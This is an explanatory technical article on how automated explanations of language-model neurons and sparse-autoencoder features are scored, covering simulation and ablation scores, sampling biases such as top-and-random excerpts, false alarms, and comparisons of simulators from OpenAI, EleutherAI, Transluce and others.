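The choice of text causes the bias. If the feature fires strongly on most of the scored excerpts, they will contain "don't stop" many times and "bus stop" hardly ever, so precision will look much better than it is. For example, the 300 neurons that Huang and colleagues tested had each scored 0.8 or more, but their precision of 0.64 and recall of 0.50 on generated sentences would correspond to a correlation of very roughly 0.57 if the same rates held in ordinary text.

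### Ablation scoring

A correlation weights a prediction error by its size alone, even if the subject model would have produced the same output with or without it. OpenAI's more demanding check, ablation scoring, puts the predictions into the subject model and measures what happens. Atkinson and Feucht describe it as the gold standard of the 2023 work. For each text, the researchers run the model normally, then run it again with the neuron's activations replaced by the simulated ones. A further run sets the neuron to its average activation on every token, which removes everything it could have signalled about the text. The score compares the damage:

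$$\text{ablation score} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\left[\text{AvgJSD}\left(m(x,\, n=s(x)) \,\|\, m(x)\right)\right]}{\mathbb{E}_x\left[\text{AvgJSD}\left(m(x,\, n=\mu) \,\|\, m(x)\right)\right]}$$

Here m(x) is the model's normal output on text x, which gives a probability for every possible next token at each position. n = s(x) means that neuron n has the simulated activations, and n = μ means that the neuron has its average activation. JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It is 0 when they are identical. AvgJSD averages JSD over the positions in a text, and 𝔼 averages over texts.

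If using the neuron's average activation changes the output by 0.010 and using the simulated activations changes it by 0.004, the score is 1 - 0.4 = 0.6. A score of 1 means the model's output is the same with the simulated activations as with the real ones. A score of 0 means the simulation does no better than the average, and a negative score means it changes the output more than the average does.

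Calibration made no difference to the correlation, but it is essential here. Without it, the neuron that peaks at 3.39 on "seminal" would receive a 10, and the rest of the network would process an activation about three times the real one. Even a perfect explanation could then get a negative score. Calibration also ensures that a useless explanation scores exactly 0. If the predictions have no correlation with the activations, the best multiplier is 0 and the best constant is the average activation, so the calibrated simulation is the same as the baseline.

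The formula has the same form as explained variance. Replacing the divergence with the squared error in the activation would give r² for calibrated predictions. For small changes, the divergence grows roughly with the square of the change, so ablation scores should probably be closer to r² than to r, with extra weight on the tokens where the neuron affects the output most. A simulator that mispredicts the activation only on tokens where it doesn't affect the output would score better on ablation than on correlation. For a neuron with almost no effect on any token, both averages in the formula are tiny, and their ratio may be mostly noise.

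According to Atkinson and Feucht, OpenAI found correlation a reasonable proxy for the ablation score, and mostly used correlation because ablation took a lot of compute. Correlation needs only the stored activations, whereas ablation requires new runs of the subject model for each neuron. Even if correlation is a reasonable proxy on average, the two scores can differ for individual neurons. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* later used the ablation score for neurons in vision models, and reports scores more than three times higher for its own explanations than for those of earlier methods.

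Even a high ablation score would show only that the explanation predicts the neuron's activations well enough for the model to behave as before, not what the neuron does.

### The check against human preferences

In the other check, people tended to prefer the higher-scoring explanations. Bills and colleagues credit paid contractors with writing their own explanations and evaluating existing ones.

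Preferences can only support the ordering of explanations. Someone may rightly prefer an explanation that scores 0.3 to one that scores 0.1, although even the better one leaves 91% of the variance unexplained. The result is therefore also compatible with the high ratings that Lee and colleagues collected for explanations with low simulation scores.

### The scores for GPT-2 XL

OpenAI found explanations scoring at least 0.8 for just over 1,000 of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons, or about one in 300. At a score of 0.8, the calibrated predictions explain 64% of the variance, which fits OpenAI's statement that these explanations account for most of the neuron's top-activating behaviour. OpenAI added that most of these neurons were not very interesting, and that GPT-4 had failed to explain many interesting ones.

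The vast majority of explanations scored poorly. The average score, on a mix of each neuron's strongest excerpts and random ones, was 0.147 in layer 10 and 0.160 for Chen's 400 neurons. Neurons in later layers tended to have lower scores than those near the input.

OpenAI compared the explanations with a token-lookup table, a baseline that uses no verbal explanation. The table stores a neuron's average activation for each token in the vocabulary. Its prediction for "stop" in a new text is the stored average for "stop", regardless of the surrounding text. On the text used to build the table, its squared error is the lowest possible for any method that considers only the current token.

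The table is harder to beat than it may seem, because GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens. The table can therefore hold tens of thousands of numbers measured on the neuron itself, while an explanation is a short phrase. It will do well on a neuron that responds to particular words but badly on one that depends on context, like the neuron for phrases about community. That neuron had an activation of 2.84 on "this" in "all in this together", but its average for "this" over all texts must be close to 0, so the table would miss the activation. OpenAI also had GPT-4 write explanations from the tokens with the highest averages in the table, which tests how much of the table's accuracy remains when a phrase replaces the numbers.

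If an explanation scores higher than the table, the neuron probably depends on context and the explanation captures some of that dependence. Dan Mossing, who ran these experiments, used such comparisons to find neurons worth a closer look, including some that respond to similes. An explanation that scores lower than the table may still be correct but incomplete. For example, "words for physical medical conditions" gives a simulator no indication that the neuron responds more to "arrest" than to "fever", while the table has a value for each word.

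### Explanation, simulator or unit

Each score depends on the explanation and the simulator as well as the neuron, and OpenAI could raise scores by changing any of the three. The low scores therefore don't show that 99.7% of GPT-2's neurons have no good short description.

Low scores were partly due to the explanations. Scores rose when GPT-4 thought up possible counterexamples to its first explanation and revised it after seeing the neuron's activations on them. People wrote better explanations than GPT-4, and more capable models wrote better ones than weaker models, though Atkinson and Feucht describe the improvement as slow. The neurons stayed the same throughout, so a low score doesn't show that no good explanation exists.

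A good explanation can also get a low score because the simulation is poor. Larger simulators did better in OpenAI's experiments, but even the best fell short of human performance. GPT-4 may badly apply an explanation that a careful person could apply well, or text-handling problems in the code may turn some of its predictions into zeros.

Scores seem to depend heavily on the units being explained. Changing the activation function, the formula a neuron applies to its input, produced models whose neurons had higher-scoring explanations. Scores dropped sharply for larger subject models, possibly because their later layers are harder to explain. A polysemantic neuron also limits how high any short explanation can score. If a neuron fires equally often and equally strongly on four unrelated things, an explanation that perfectly describes only one of them has a recall of a quarter and a correlation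 of about 0.5.

Leo Gao searched for directions that are easier to explain than single neurons. He started from a random direction in layer 10 and had GPT-4 explain it and simulate its activations. He then held the predictions fixed and adjusted the direction to correlate better with them, which is possible because the correlation changes smoothly with the direction. Repeating these steps gave directions with an average score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. That average was higher than the scores of about 98.5% of the neurons OpenAI had scored. The explainer and simulator could evidently produce high scores when given suitable units.

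Gao's procedure chooses directions by their scores, so it would favour any direction whose activations the simulator can easily predict, such as one that fires on a few easily named words. GPT-2 XL may make little use of such a direction. The result is good evidence that neurons are poorly suited to this test, but much weaker evidence that the directions are the units GPT-2 XL computes with.

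## 2023 to 2025: which texts the score is computed on

Gao's average score of 0.718 for directions and the average of 0.147 for neurons both come from excerpts that OpenAI picked partly because the unit fired strongly on them. Scores on ordinary text are generally lower, and they are hard to measure because many units rarely fire on it.

### Rare firing

Suppose that a unit fires on one token in 10,000. Ten random excerpts of 64 tokens contain 640 tokens, and the chance that the unit fires on none of them is

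$$(1 - 0.0001)^{640} \approx 0.94$$

A sparse-autoencoder feature's activation is exactly 0 whenever it isn't firing. In a sample where it never fires, the true activations don't vary, so the correlation is undefined. GPT-2's neurons are rarely at exactly 0, so they would still get a score, but it would depend on how well the simulator predicted meaningless fluctuations like the -0.01 on "bi".

This calculation treats every token as independent, but firings tend to cluster in real text, which makes an empty sample even more likely. A feature for chess terms, for example, might fire 20 times in one article and not at all in the next thousand articles.

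A larger random sample would help, but it would need 100,000 tokens to contain ten firing tokens on average. That is over 1,500 excerpts, each with its own simulator call, while OpenAI used ten excerpts. The score would still depend heavily on those ten or so firing tokens, so another random sample could give a noticeably different result.

Finding where a unit fires takes much less compute than simulating it. A single pass of GPT-2 XL over a pool of text produces the activations of all 307,200 neurons. In a pool of 60,000 excerpts, the unit in the example would fire on about 384 tokens, which is plenty for a test if the researchers choose excerpts by activation.

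### Five strong excerpts and five random ones

According to Huang and colleagues, OpenAI scored each neuron's explanation on ten excerpts, five that contained the neuron's highest activations and five random ones. The correlation over all ten is a top-and-random score, while a random-only score uses only random excerpts.

The five strongest excerpts make up about 0.01% of the pool. If a unit fires on one token in 10,000, there is a 97% chance that it fires on no token in the five random excerpts. The strong excerpts therefore test whether the simulator can find the right tokens in text where the unit is very active, while the random ones mostly test whether it predicts activations where there are none.

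A random-only score on enough text would also cover the unit's weak and moderate activations in their normal proportions. The top-and-random set leaves most of them out. This matters most for polysemantic neurons. If a neuron has four unrelated triggers and one causes slightly higher peaks than the others, that trigger could fill all five strong excerpts. An explanation of that trigger alone might then score close to 1 on the top-and-random set, but about 0.5 on a large random sample.

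OpenAI had a reason to score explanations on excerpts where the neuron activates strongly. Atkinson and Feucht explain that a polysemantic neuron may have no simple explanation, so a low random-only score could be due to the neuron rather than the method. Scoring on strong excerpts tests the method as if the problem of polysemantic units were already solved. That makes sense for judging a new method, but a high score then gives less information about the individual neuron.

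### How the mix hides false alarms

The mix also raises scores by changing how often the simulator has a chance to be wrong. This is easiest to see when both the unit and the simulator are either on or off. Let TP be the number of firing tokens that the simulator marks (hits), FP the number of other tokens that it marks (false alarms), FN the number of firing tokens that it misses, and TN the number of tokens on which both are off. The Pearson correlation is then

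$$r = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

When firing is rare, TN is far larger than the other three. The terms containing it nearly cancel, which gives the square-root rule mentioned earlier:

$$r \approx \frac{TP}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)}} = \sqrt{\text{precision} \times \text{recall}}$$

Take a simpler version of the "stop" feature, which fires only after "don't", and a simulator that marks every "stop". Each of the five strong excerpts contains one "don't stop". Recall is 1 in every case, so the score depends on how many other uses of "stop" the text contains:

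| Scored text | Precision | r |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Five strong and five random excerpts, no other "stop" | 1 | 1 |
| The same, but one random excerpt mentions a bus stop | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Ordinary text, where one "stop" in ten follows "don't" | 0.1 | 0.32 |

The explanation, the simulator and the feature are the same in each row.

The choice of text can change which explanation scores higher. Suppose a second explanation is "'don't stop' in song lyrics", which causes no false alarms but covers only three of the five firings in the strong excerpts and half of those in ordinary text. It scores 0.77 on the top-and-random set, below the broad explanation's 0.91, but 0.71 on ordinary text, where the broad explanation scores 0.32. A researcher who used top-and-random scores to choose between them would pick the worse description of the feature's usual behaviour.

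OpenAI's team knew that explanations were too broad. Bills and colleagues' contributions list credits Gao with being the first to notice this and with discovering a "don't stop" neuron.

Huang and colleagues calculate how easily a false alarm can go unnoticed, using the example of a neuron that fires only on "2000" but has the explanation "year 2000 and 2001". On a test that gives both years equal weight, half of what the explanation predicts is wrong. The top-and-random score can reflect this error only if "2001" appears in the scored text, which would happen mainly in the five random excerpts. If one excerpt in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five does is about 0.5%. Raising that chance to 95% would take around 3,000 random excerpts.

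The strong excerpts can contain false alarms too. An excerpt about the year 2000 is more likely than most to mention 2001, and a simulator that marked both would lose some of its score. Huang and colleagues' calculation leaves this out, so it probably overstates the problem for words that tend to appear together. It applies better to "don't stop" and "bus stop", which are unlikely to appear in the same excerpt.

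EleutherAI made a broader version of this objection in 2024, arguing that random texts are poor counterexamples because they rarely contain anything that a broad explanation would wrongly cover. It expects the problem to grow with larger sparse autoencoders, whose features are rarer and more specific.

For example, a simulator might mark 80% of the firing tokens and wrongly mark one in 1,000 of the others. It would score about 0.86 on a top-and-random set in which the unit fires on ten of the 640 tokens. On ordinary text, it would score about 0.60 if the unit fires on one token in 1,000, 0.24 at one in 10,000 and 0.08 at one in 100,000. The top-and-random score could stay near 0.86 in all three cases, because that set always contains the strongest excerpts.

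### Sampling the whole range of activations

Stratified sampling sorts the texts on which a unit fires into bands by activation strength and takes the same number from each, rather than taking only the strongest. EleutherAI took five texts from each of ten bands and added 20 random texts on which the feature didn't fire.

EleutherAI applied this to a simpler test than simulation, in which a model only has to identify which texts contain the feature. One reason was that simulation needs much longer prompts. Simulating a feature on five examples took about 24,000 prompt tokens, compared with fewer than 800 for the simpler test. With a fixed number of tokens, a researcher can get either a graded prediction for every token of a few texts or a yes-or-no judgement on many texts.

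The results were worse in the weaker activation bands, and a set of top-activating and random texts would have included few examples from those bands. EleutherAI suggests that weak activations are often less related to what the feature represents, particularly in smaller autoencoders. If so, some of the errors in those bands are not caused by a poor explanation.

The texts given to the explainer also mattered. EleutherAI compared explanations written from a feature's top 10, 20 or 40 texts with explanations written from texts across its whole range. The explanations from the top texts were too narrow and did worse on the stratified test. Atkinson and Feucht, however, report that strong excerpts gave better explanations than random ones at OpenAI. The two findings are compatible because a rare neuron usually doesn't fire on a random excerpt, whereas EleutherAI's wider samples seem to have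 consisted of texts on which the feature fired. EleutherAI also notes that explanations should score better when the explainer's texts resemble the test texts. Explanations written from only the strongest excerpts should therefore do well on a test in which half the excerpts are equally strong.

In October 2023, Bricken and co-workers at Anthropic published early work on sparse-autoencoder features that also used a range of activations. According to EleutherAI, they gave the explainer 49 examples from different parts of the range. For scoring, they had a simulator predict activations token by token, as OpenAI did, but compared the predictions with the real activations using the Spearman correlation. A later survey classes their scoring sample as top-and-random. Their scores differ from OpenAI's in the units explained, the explainer's examples and the correlation measure, so a higher average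 for features wouldn't by itself show that features are easier to explain than neurons.

Stratified sampling can miss false alarms. In EleutherAI's test, the feature fired on 50 of the 70 texts, and the other 20 were random. An explanation that was right only about the feature's strongest activations would have failed, but "the word 'stop'" could still have passed, because 20 random texts may not mention a bus stop.

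EleutherAI therefore tried to find harder counterexamples among texts that activate features with directions similar to that of the feature being explained. For the "don't stop" feature, these might include texts with other uses of "stop". But a text that activates a similar feature can also activate the one being explained, in which case it is not a counterexample. EleutherAI had not fully dealt with this problem and left the results in an appendix.

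### Testing the best explanations on new sentences

Huang and colleagues' test of 300 high-scoring neurons shows how much a top-and-random score can miss. They chose the neurons at random from the about 1,700 in GPT-2 XL that scored at least 0.8, the top 0.6% of the model's neurons. They treated each explanation as a claim that the neuron fires on everything the explanation covers and nothing else.

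The test for false alarms uses GPT-3.5 to list 20 words or phrases that the explanation covers and write a sentence around each. For the explanation "color-related words", it would give "violet" and "magenta" equal weight, however rarely "magenta" appears in ordinary text, so it can find errors that would almost never show up in five random excerpts.

Sentences generated from an explanation can't show what it leaves out. To find these omissions, Huang and colleagues searched a large corpus for phrases on which the neuron fired and asked GPT-3.5 whether the explanation covered them. They checked the test sentences by hand and found more than 95% valid. Most of the mistakes involved explanations about spelling, because GPT-3.5 doesn't have direct access to the letters in a token. They used a program to check explanations about spelling instead, and removed ambiguous cases.

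The average F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1, was 0.56. Explanations paired with random neurons scored 0. The explanations therefore contained information about their neurons, but far less than one might expect from a correlation of 0.8.

Some errors were of the "stop" type, in which the right word appears in the wrong context. One neuron, explained as "the word 'most' and words related to comparison", fired on "most people" but not in "the most talented artist in the group". Other explanations omitted some of what the neuron fired on. For example, the "days of the week" neuron also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

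The test may be too strict about weak activations. It counts any activation above zero as firing, so the 0.12 on "contributions" in the biophysics excerpt would count as much as the 3.39 on "seminal". The difference between 0.12 and 0 would hardly affect a correlation.

A second version of Huang and colleagues' test allows a partial check of this. They trained a small classifier on each neuron's activation, so the threshold was learned instead of fixed at zero. The average F1 rose only from 0.56 to 0.60. The classifier also raised the result for random pairings from 0 to 0.29, so even this small improvement may not be due to a better threshold. Weak activations therefore don't seem to explain most of the errors.

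Simulation score and F1 were almost uncorrelated (-0.1) across the 300 neurons. All the neurons scored between 0.8 and 1, and such a narrow range tends to hide a relationship, so explanations that score 0.8 may still be better than those that score 0.2. But the result suggests there is little point in ranking explanations by score once they are above 0.8.

### Two sanity checks

Huang and colleagues changed the texts and the measure together, so their results can't show which change was responsible. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) varied the two separately in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*. They tested 18 ways of scoring explanations, including Pearson and Spearman correlation on both uniform random samples and top-and-random ones.

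Two checks used units from language and vision models, starting from the correct labels for each unit, such as which images contain a dog. One check removed half of the positive labels at random, to imitate an explanation that is too narrow. The other added random positive labels until there were twice as many, to imitate one that is too broad. A reasonable score should fall in both cases. A measure passed if its score fell by at least 0.001, a very small amount on a scale from 0 to 1, for more than 90% of units.

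They also ran a more direct test on units whose function they knew, such as the outputs of an image classifier. They scored many pairings of units and explanations, and measured how consistently the correct pairings scored higher than the wrong ones. This measure is 1 for a perfect result and roughly 0 for guessing.

| Measure and sample | Score falls when half the labels are missing | Score falls when labels are doubled | Separating correct from wrong explanations |
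| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pearson, uniform | 99.4% | 99.9% | 0.88 |
| Pearson, top-and-random | 87.8% | 60.3% | 0.66 |
| Spearman, uniform | 64.1% | 49.2% | 0.09 |
| Spearman, top-and-random | 80.0% | 59.8% | 0.34 |

Pearson correlation on uniform samples passed both checks and separated correct explanations from wrong ones better than all the other measures. With top-and-random sampling, it often failed to detect explanations that were too broad. The formula was the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the sampling.

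For example, suppose a unit is active on one input in 500 and the original labels match it perfectly. Over the whole dataset, removing half the positive labels gives a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, while doubling their number gives a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1. In both cases, the correlation falls from 1 to about 0.71.

Oikarinen and colleagues used a sample of 25 strongly activating inputs and 25 random ones. With such a sample, removing half the labels affects about half of the strong inputs and lowers the correlation to about 0.58. Adding labels until half of them are wrong usually leaves the score at 1, because the extra labels are spread over the rest of the dataset and there is a 95% chance that none of them falls on the 25 random inputs.

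Spearman correlation, by contrast, does very badly on uniform samples, where the order of the many inactive inputs dominates the ranking, and somewhat better on top-and-random ones. Anthropic used Spearman, so its choice of sample was probably better than a uniform one, although Pearson correlation on a uniform sample did far better than Spearman on either kind.

These checks don't directly test OpenAI's set-up. The label checks used ground-truth labels with no simulator, and half of the sampled inputs were strong ones. In OpenAI's ten excerpts, the neuron doesn't fire on most of the 640 tokens, including many around the peaks. Those neighbouring tokens can expose some false alarms, such as when a simulator marks "cardiac" as well as "arrest".

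Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the check using real broader categories, instead of random extra labels, to model broad explanations, and the results were essentially the same. They think top-and-random sampling explains why Huang and colleagues found low F1 scores for neurons with high simulation scores. That is plausible, although the weak activations in Huang and colleagues' test may also have contributed.

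### When strong excerpts make sense

OpenAI's claim about its best explanations covered only the neurons' top-activating behaviour, and strongly activating excerpts are the right texts for testing that. It is a mistake to read the score as a measure of how well the explanation covers everything the neuron does.

The case for concentrating on the strongest activations is better for sparse-autoencoder features than for neurons. In *Beyond Top Activations* (2026), Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues criticise evaluations that use only the strongest inputs, but they accept in the supplementary material that such inputs may describe these features better than neurons, because each feature is more likely to represent a single thing. EleutherAI's view that weak activations are often unrelated to the feature also supports this case. If both are right, leaving out the weak activations loses less for a feature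 than for a polysemantic neuron.

For neurons, leaving out the weak activations is riskier. An explanation that covers only the strongest activations can miss most of a neuron's effect on the output, which *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* measured by setting the neuron's activation to 0. The paper also found roles of neurons that weren't apparent from the inputs that activated them most strongly.

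None of this protects against false alarms, which are a problem even when the strongest texts represent the unit well. The practical reason to use the top-and-random set is that a large uniform sample costs too much, especially with human raters. *Beyond Top Activations* estimates that having people label 50,000 images for one neuron and one explanation would cost about $600, or around $1 million for a few thousand neurons.

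It uses importance sampling, which selects informative inputs more often than uniform sampling would and gives each one less weight to compensate. On average, the result approximates the score on the whole dataset, but it requires far fewer labels.

Reweighting alone isn't enough to correct a score computed on OpenAI's ten excerpts. In a pool of 60,000, the five strongest excerpts would represent only themselves, while each of the five random ones would represent about 12,000 others. If one random excerpt mentioned a bus stop, that false alarm would count for far more than all five correct predictions, and the score for "the word 'stop'" would drop from 1 to about 0.02. Neither is close to 0.32, the explanation's correct score on ordinary text. A better sample would include many excerpts containing "stop", whether or not the feature fires on them, and weight them by how common they are.

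## 2023 to 2026: smaller, trained and non-text simulators

GPT-2 XL's published scores all come from one simulator, the 2023 version of GPT-4. Another simulator would give the same explanations different scores, even on the same excerpts. Atkinson and Feucht report that larger simulators did better in OpenAI's experiments, so part of any rise in scores between studies may come from the simulator.

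That is a reason to use the largest model available, but few researchers outside OpenAI could use GPT-4 this way, and fewer could afford to.

### GPT-3.5 in place of GPT-4

Lee and colleagues studied which prompts make an explainer write better explanations. They used GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct as the simulator instead of GPT-4 because OpenAI's interface didn't return GPT-4's token probabilities, which the read-out requires.

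One of their samples contained only neurons with published scores above 0.35. They had GPT-4 explain these neurons again with OpenAI's original prompt, and the new explanations averaged 0.228. The weaker simulator probably explains part of the drop. The published explanations had also gone through extra rounds of refinement, and a sample chosen for high scores always includes some neurons that scored high by luck.

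The comparison between explainers is more informative. The "summary" prompt in this table gives the explainer the plain text, then a list of the most active tokens, instead of putting a number after every token. The authors who rated the explanations didn't know which prompt had produced each one.

| Explainer and prompt | Score, random neurons | Score, neurons above 0.35 | Human rating out of 5, neurons above 0.35 |
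| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5, original | 0.096 | 0.242 | 3.49 |
| GPT-3.5, summary | 0.125 | 0.293 | 4.31 |
| GPT-4, original | 0.121 | 0.228 | 4.37 |
| GPT-4, summary | 0.124 | 0.225 | 4.40 |

With the original prompt, the raters rated GPT-3.5's explanations almost one point below GPT-4's, but GPT-3.5's got a slightly higher simulation score on the same kind of neuron. With the summary prompt, GPT-3.5's explanations scored far higher than GPT-4's. By contrast, when OpenAI used GPT-4 as the simulator, more capable explainers got higher scores.

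The samples differed in size (20 neurons per layer for GPT-3.5's explanations and 10 for GPT-4's), but the standard errors are around 0.005 or less, so sampling is unlikely to explain a gap of 0.07. Perhaps GPT-3.5 writes simpler explanations, which a GPT-3.5 simulator applies more reliably than GPT-4's subtler ones. Lee and colleagues' data can't confirm that. If it is right, a weak simulator gives higher scores to the explanations it can follow, which is worse than lowering all scores equally.

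### The cost of simulating millions of features

Sparse autoencoders made cost a much bigger problem. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) points out that Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders for two of Google's small models, alone would need tens of millions of explanations. Doing the same for the larger Llama models could take hundreds of millions or billions.

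Chen repeats that paper's cost estimates, which assume a Llama model with 70 billion parameters as the scorer and 100 excerpts per feature. Scoring 100,000 features would cost about $3,600 with all-at-once simulation, or about $588 with a yes-or-no judgement on each whole excerpt. At those rates, scoring one explanation for each of ten million features would cost about $360,000 or $59,000, and comparing two explanations per feature would double the cost.

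Many groups moved to yes-or-no scoring, most obviously because its much shorter prompts make it cheaper. The model can write its answer as ordinary text, so researchers can use closed models that don't reveal their token probabilities. The savings can also pay for tests on near misses, which EleutherAI wanted in order to expose explanations that are too broad. By 2026, SAEBench, a benchmark for comparing sparse autoencoders, used yes-or-no scoring. The Neuronpedia scoring runs that Chen analysed used a similar method, a yes-or-no question about marked tokens. But a judgement on a whole excerpt doesn't show which token the unit fires on, or how strongly. The explanation "Famous titles and their continuation" could pass on every title in the list, even though it omits where in a title the feature peaks.

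### A small simulator trained for the task

In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues at Transluce (2024) kept the token-by-token predictions but reduced the compute the simulator needed. They studied Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 458,752 MLP neurons. Because these neurons can have strongly negative or strongly positive activations, the team explained each direction separately. They wanted to generate 25 candidate explanations per direction and keep the best, which meant scoring nearly 23 million explanations.

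All-at-once simulation was too slow for Choi and colleagues' purposes, because a model has to be large to do the task from instructions alone and the prompt needs a separator and a placeholder for every token. They fine-tuned a small model, another copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on examples of the task. At every position in a text, the fine-tuned simulator predicts the unit's activation as a whole number from 0 to 10 instead of predicting the next token.

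Its input is the explanation followed by the text in its natural form, without instructions, solved examples or activation slots. One training example pairs "phrases indicating due dates or deadlines for submissions or applications" with "Submissions are due September 1st". A single pass through the model gives a prediction for every token.

The simulator and the subject model also split text into the same tokens, which removed the alignment problems of OpenAI's code but created a new problem. Some neurons fire on the special markers that set off the parts of a chat, and their explanations name those markers. The simulator's tokeniser turned each name into the marker itself, so the simulator couldn't score these explanations at first. Choi and colleagues added four new tokens to the vocabulary as stand-ins for the markers.

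#### Training data

Training required real activations, which were easy to get, and thousands of accurate explanations, which would have cost too much to write by hand. The team therefore trained in two rounds.

For the first round, they took 2,109 neurons and collected 25 excerpts for each direction, 20 with the strongest activations and five chosen at random. They paired each excerpt with a random candidate explanation, regardless of quality, which gave about 105,000 pairs. The simulator trained on these pairs then scored the candidates for a new sample of 2,000 neurons. In the second round, they trained another simulator on only the best-scoring explanations, with five excerpts for each, and used it for the actual scoring.

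Training on bad explanations can teach a simulator to partly ignore explanations. The target is the true activation even when the explanation is wrong, so the simulator does best by relying partly on which tokens tend to activate neurons in general. The second round of training should reduce this reliance, but Choi and colleagues used the first simulator to select the explanations for that round. They report no shuffled-explanation control, in which each unit gets another unit's explanation, so it is hard to know how much of the reliance remained.

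The final simulator uses the explanation, though. For one neuron, the scores of five candidate explanations ranged from 0.01 for "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation" to 0.86 for a list of word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "CAB". All five would have scored the same if the simulator had ignored the explanation.

#### Agreement with a larger simulator

Choi and colleagues also used Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which has about nine times as many parameters, to score two sets of explanations for 100 neurons, one from their automated pipeline and one from a human expert. They used a prompt in OpenAI's style and did not fine-tune the model.

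| | Fine-tuned 8B simulator | Prompted 70B simulator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average score, automated explanations | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| Average score, human explanations | 0.55 | 0.34 |
| Neurons where the automated one scored higher | 75 of 100 | 65 of 100 |

Both simulators give the automated explanations higher scores, by a similar proportion. Both also give an explainer higher scores when it is shown highlighted text than when it is shown a number after every token, which fits Lee and colleagues' results for GPT-3.5. The paper gives no correlation between the two simulators' scores for individual explanations, so the scores could still differ for many of them.

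Score levels depend on the simulator. Training a small simulator raised the average score from 0.38 to 0.61 on the same neurons and explanations. The 0.61 is therefore not directly comparable with OpenAI's average of about 0.15, which also came from a different subject model, explainer and mix of excerpts.

The pipeline beat the human expert with 25 attempts, whereas the expert wrote only about three explanations per neuron. The expert was one of the paper's authors and the best of four annotators, and could check drafts against the simulator's score. The result shows that many attempts followed by a selection step beat a few careful ones, but it may not show that the explainer writes better than a person.

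#### Speed, and choosing the best of 25

Scoring one explanation for every neuron, in both directions, takes 116 GPU-hours. Scoring all 25 explanations took 2,891 GPU-hours and cost $5,174, or about 0.02 cents per explanation. The cost per excerpt was roughly 40 times lower than the estimate for all-at-once simulation with a 70-billion-parameter model. This comparison is loose because it sets an actual cost against an estimate, and the excerpts differ in length. Writing the explanations cost $15,951, so scoring was no longer the main expense.

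When scoring takes little compute, it is practical to generate many explanations and keep the best. The average score of the best explanation rises quickly over the first few candidates and then flattens. A power-law curve fitted to results for up to 25 candidates correctly predicted the averages for up to 50. Choi and colleagues then used GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model, to generate 50 explanations for each of 2,000 neurons, and fine-tuned the same model to write the top-scoring one directly. They estimate that the original model would need 150 attempts to match the fine-tuned model's best of 50. Training an 8-billion-parameter Llama explainer on the improved explanations raised scores slightly further.

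In this arrangement, the same simulator selects the winning explanations, determines what the explainer is trained on, and scores the result. Testing on fresh excerpts offers some protection. On 100 neurons, the winning explanations scored only 0.04 lower on text not used in the selection, so their high scores weren't just due to lucky excerpts. But if the simulator has learned a false link between certain wordings and certain activations, it will make the same errors on fresh text. Choi and colleagues warn of this, and say that their simulator could come to favor explanations that people find less clear. The 70B simulator, which had none of this training, still scored the automated explanations higher, which is reassuring, although the gap was smaller and less consistent across neurons.

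### Image models as simulators

*Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* explains each neuron of an image classifier as a weighted list of concepts. It uses SigLIP, a model trained to score how well a text fits an image, as the simulator instead of a language model. For each image, SigLIP estimates the probability that each concept is present, and the weighted sum of these probabilities is the predicted activation. The simulator has to score each concept separately because a photograph can show several at once, such as a dog, a ball and some grass.

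The paper's best explainer also uses a SigLIP model, though a different one. That raised the suspicion that explainer and simulator simply share the same view of what counts as, say, "fur". To check, the researchers swapped the simulator for CLIP, an earlier model that also matches images with text. These are the average correlations with the CLIP simulator for a late layer of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier:

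| Explanation method | Score with CLIP as simulator |
| --- | --- |
| Linear explanation, made with SigLIP | 0.296 |
| Linear explanation, made from labels | 0.255 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.173 |
| Network Dissection | 0.100 |
| MILAN | 0.079 |

All the methods scored lower with the CLIP simulator than with SigLIP, probably because this CLIP model is weaker and wasn't designed to judge many concepts independently. The explanations made with SigLIP lost the most, so being scored by a related model had been helping them, but they still came first. The ranking is more trustworthy because it held with a different simulator. CLIP-Dissect stayed well behind, even though it builds its explanations with CLIP and so might have gained from a CLIP simulator.

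Language-model studies often have the same overlap between explainer and simulator. OpenAI used GPT-4 for both roles, and Lee and colleagues used GPT-3.5 models for both in half of their experiments. Neither study includes a swap like this one.

### Five simulators on the same 400 neurons

Chen (2026) made the most direct comparison of simulators for language-model neurons. Chen sampled 400 GPT-2 XL neurons from OpenAI's release and kept GPT-4's explanation and OpenAI's ten excerpts for each neuron, so that only the simulator changed.

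| Simulator | Mean simulation score |
| --- | --- |
| Jev, ten answer levels | 0.197 |
| GPT-4, as published in 2023 | 0.160 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.125 |
| Laya, 322 million parameters | 0.012 |
| Laya, 421 million parameters | 0.000 |

Jev rated each token on a ten-level scale from "nothing to do with the description" to "the strongest possible instance of the description". The predicted activation was again an expected value over the levels. Jev scored higher than GPT-4 on 256 of the 400 neurons, although its lead came mostly from predicting which excerpts were active rather than which tokens within them. With shuffled explanations, its average score fell to 0.017.

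Chen acknowledges that Jev may have been trained on some of the answers. OpenAI's neurons, explanations and activations had been public since 2023, and Jev's makers don't disclose its training data.

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with OpenAI's all-at-once prompt, reached almost four fifths of GPT-4's average score. It beat GPT-4 on 182 of the 400 neurons, and Chen's test did not clearly separate the two. This is surprisingly good for a small model not trained for the task, since Choi and colleagues thought a prompted simulator had to be large. However, low scores may make a difference hard to see. GPT-4's median score on these neurons is only 0.099, so even GPT-4 predicts almost nothing for half of them.

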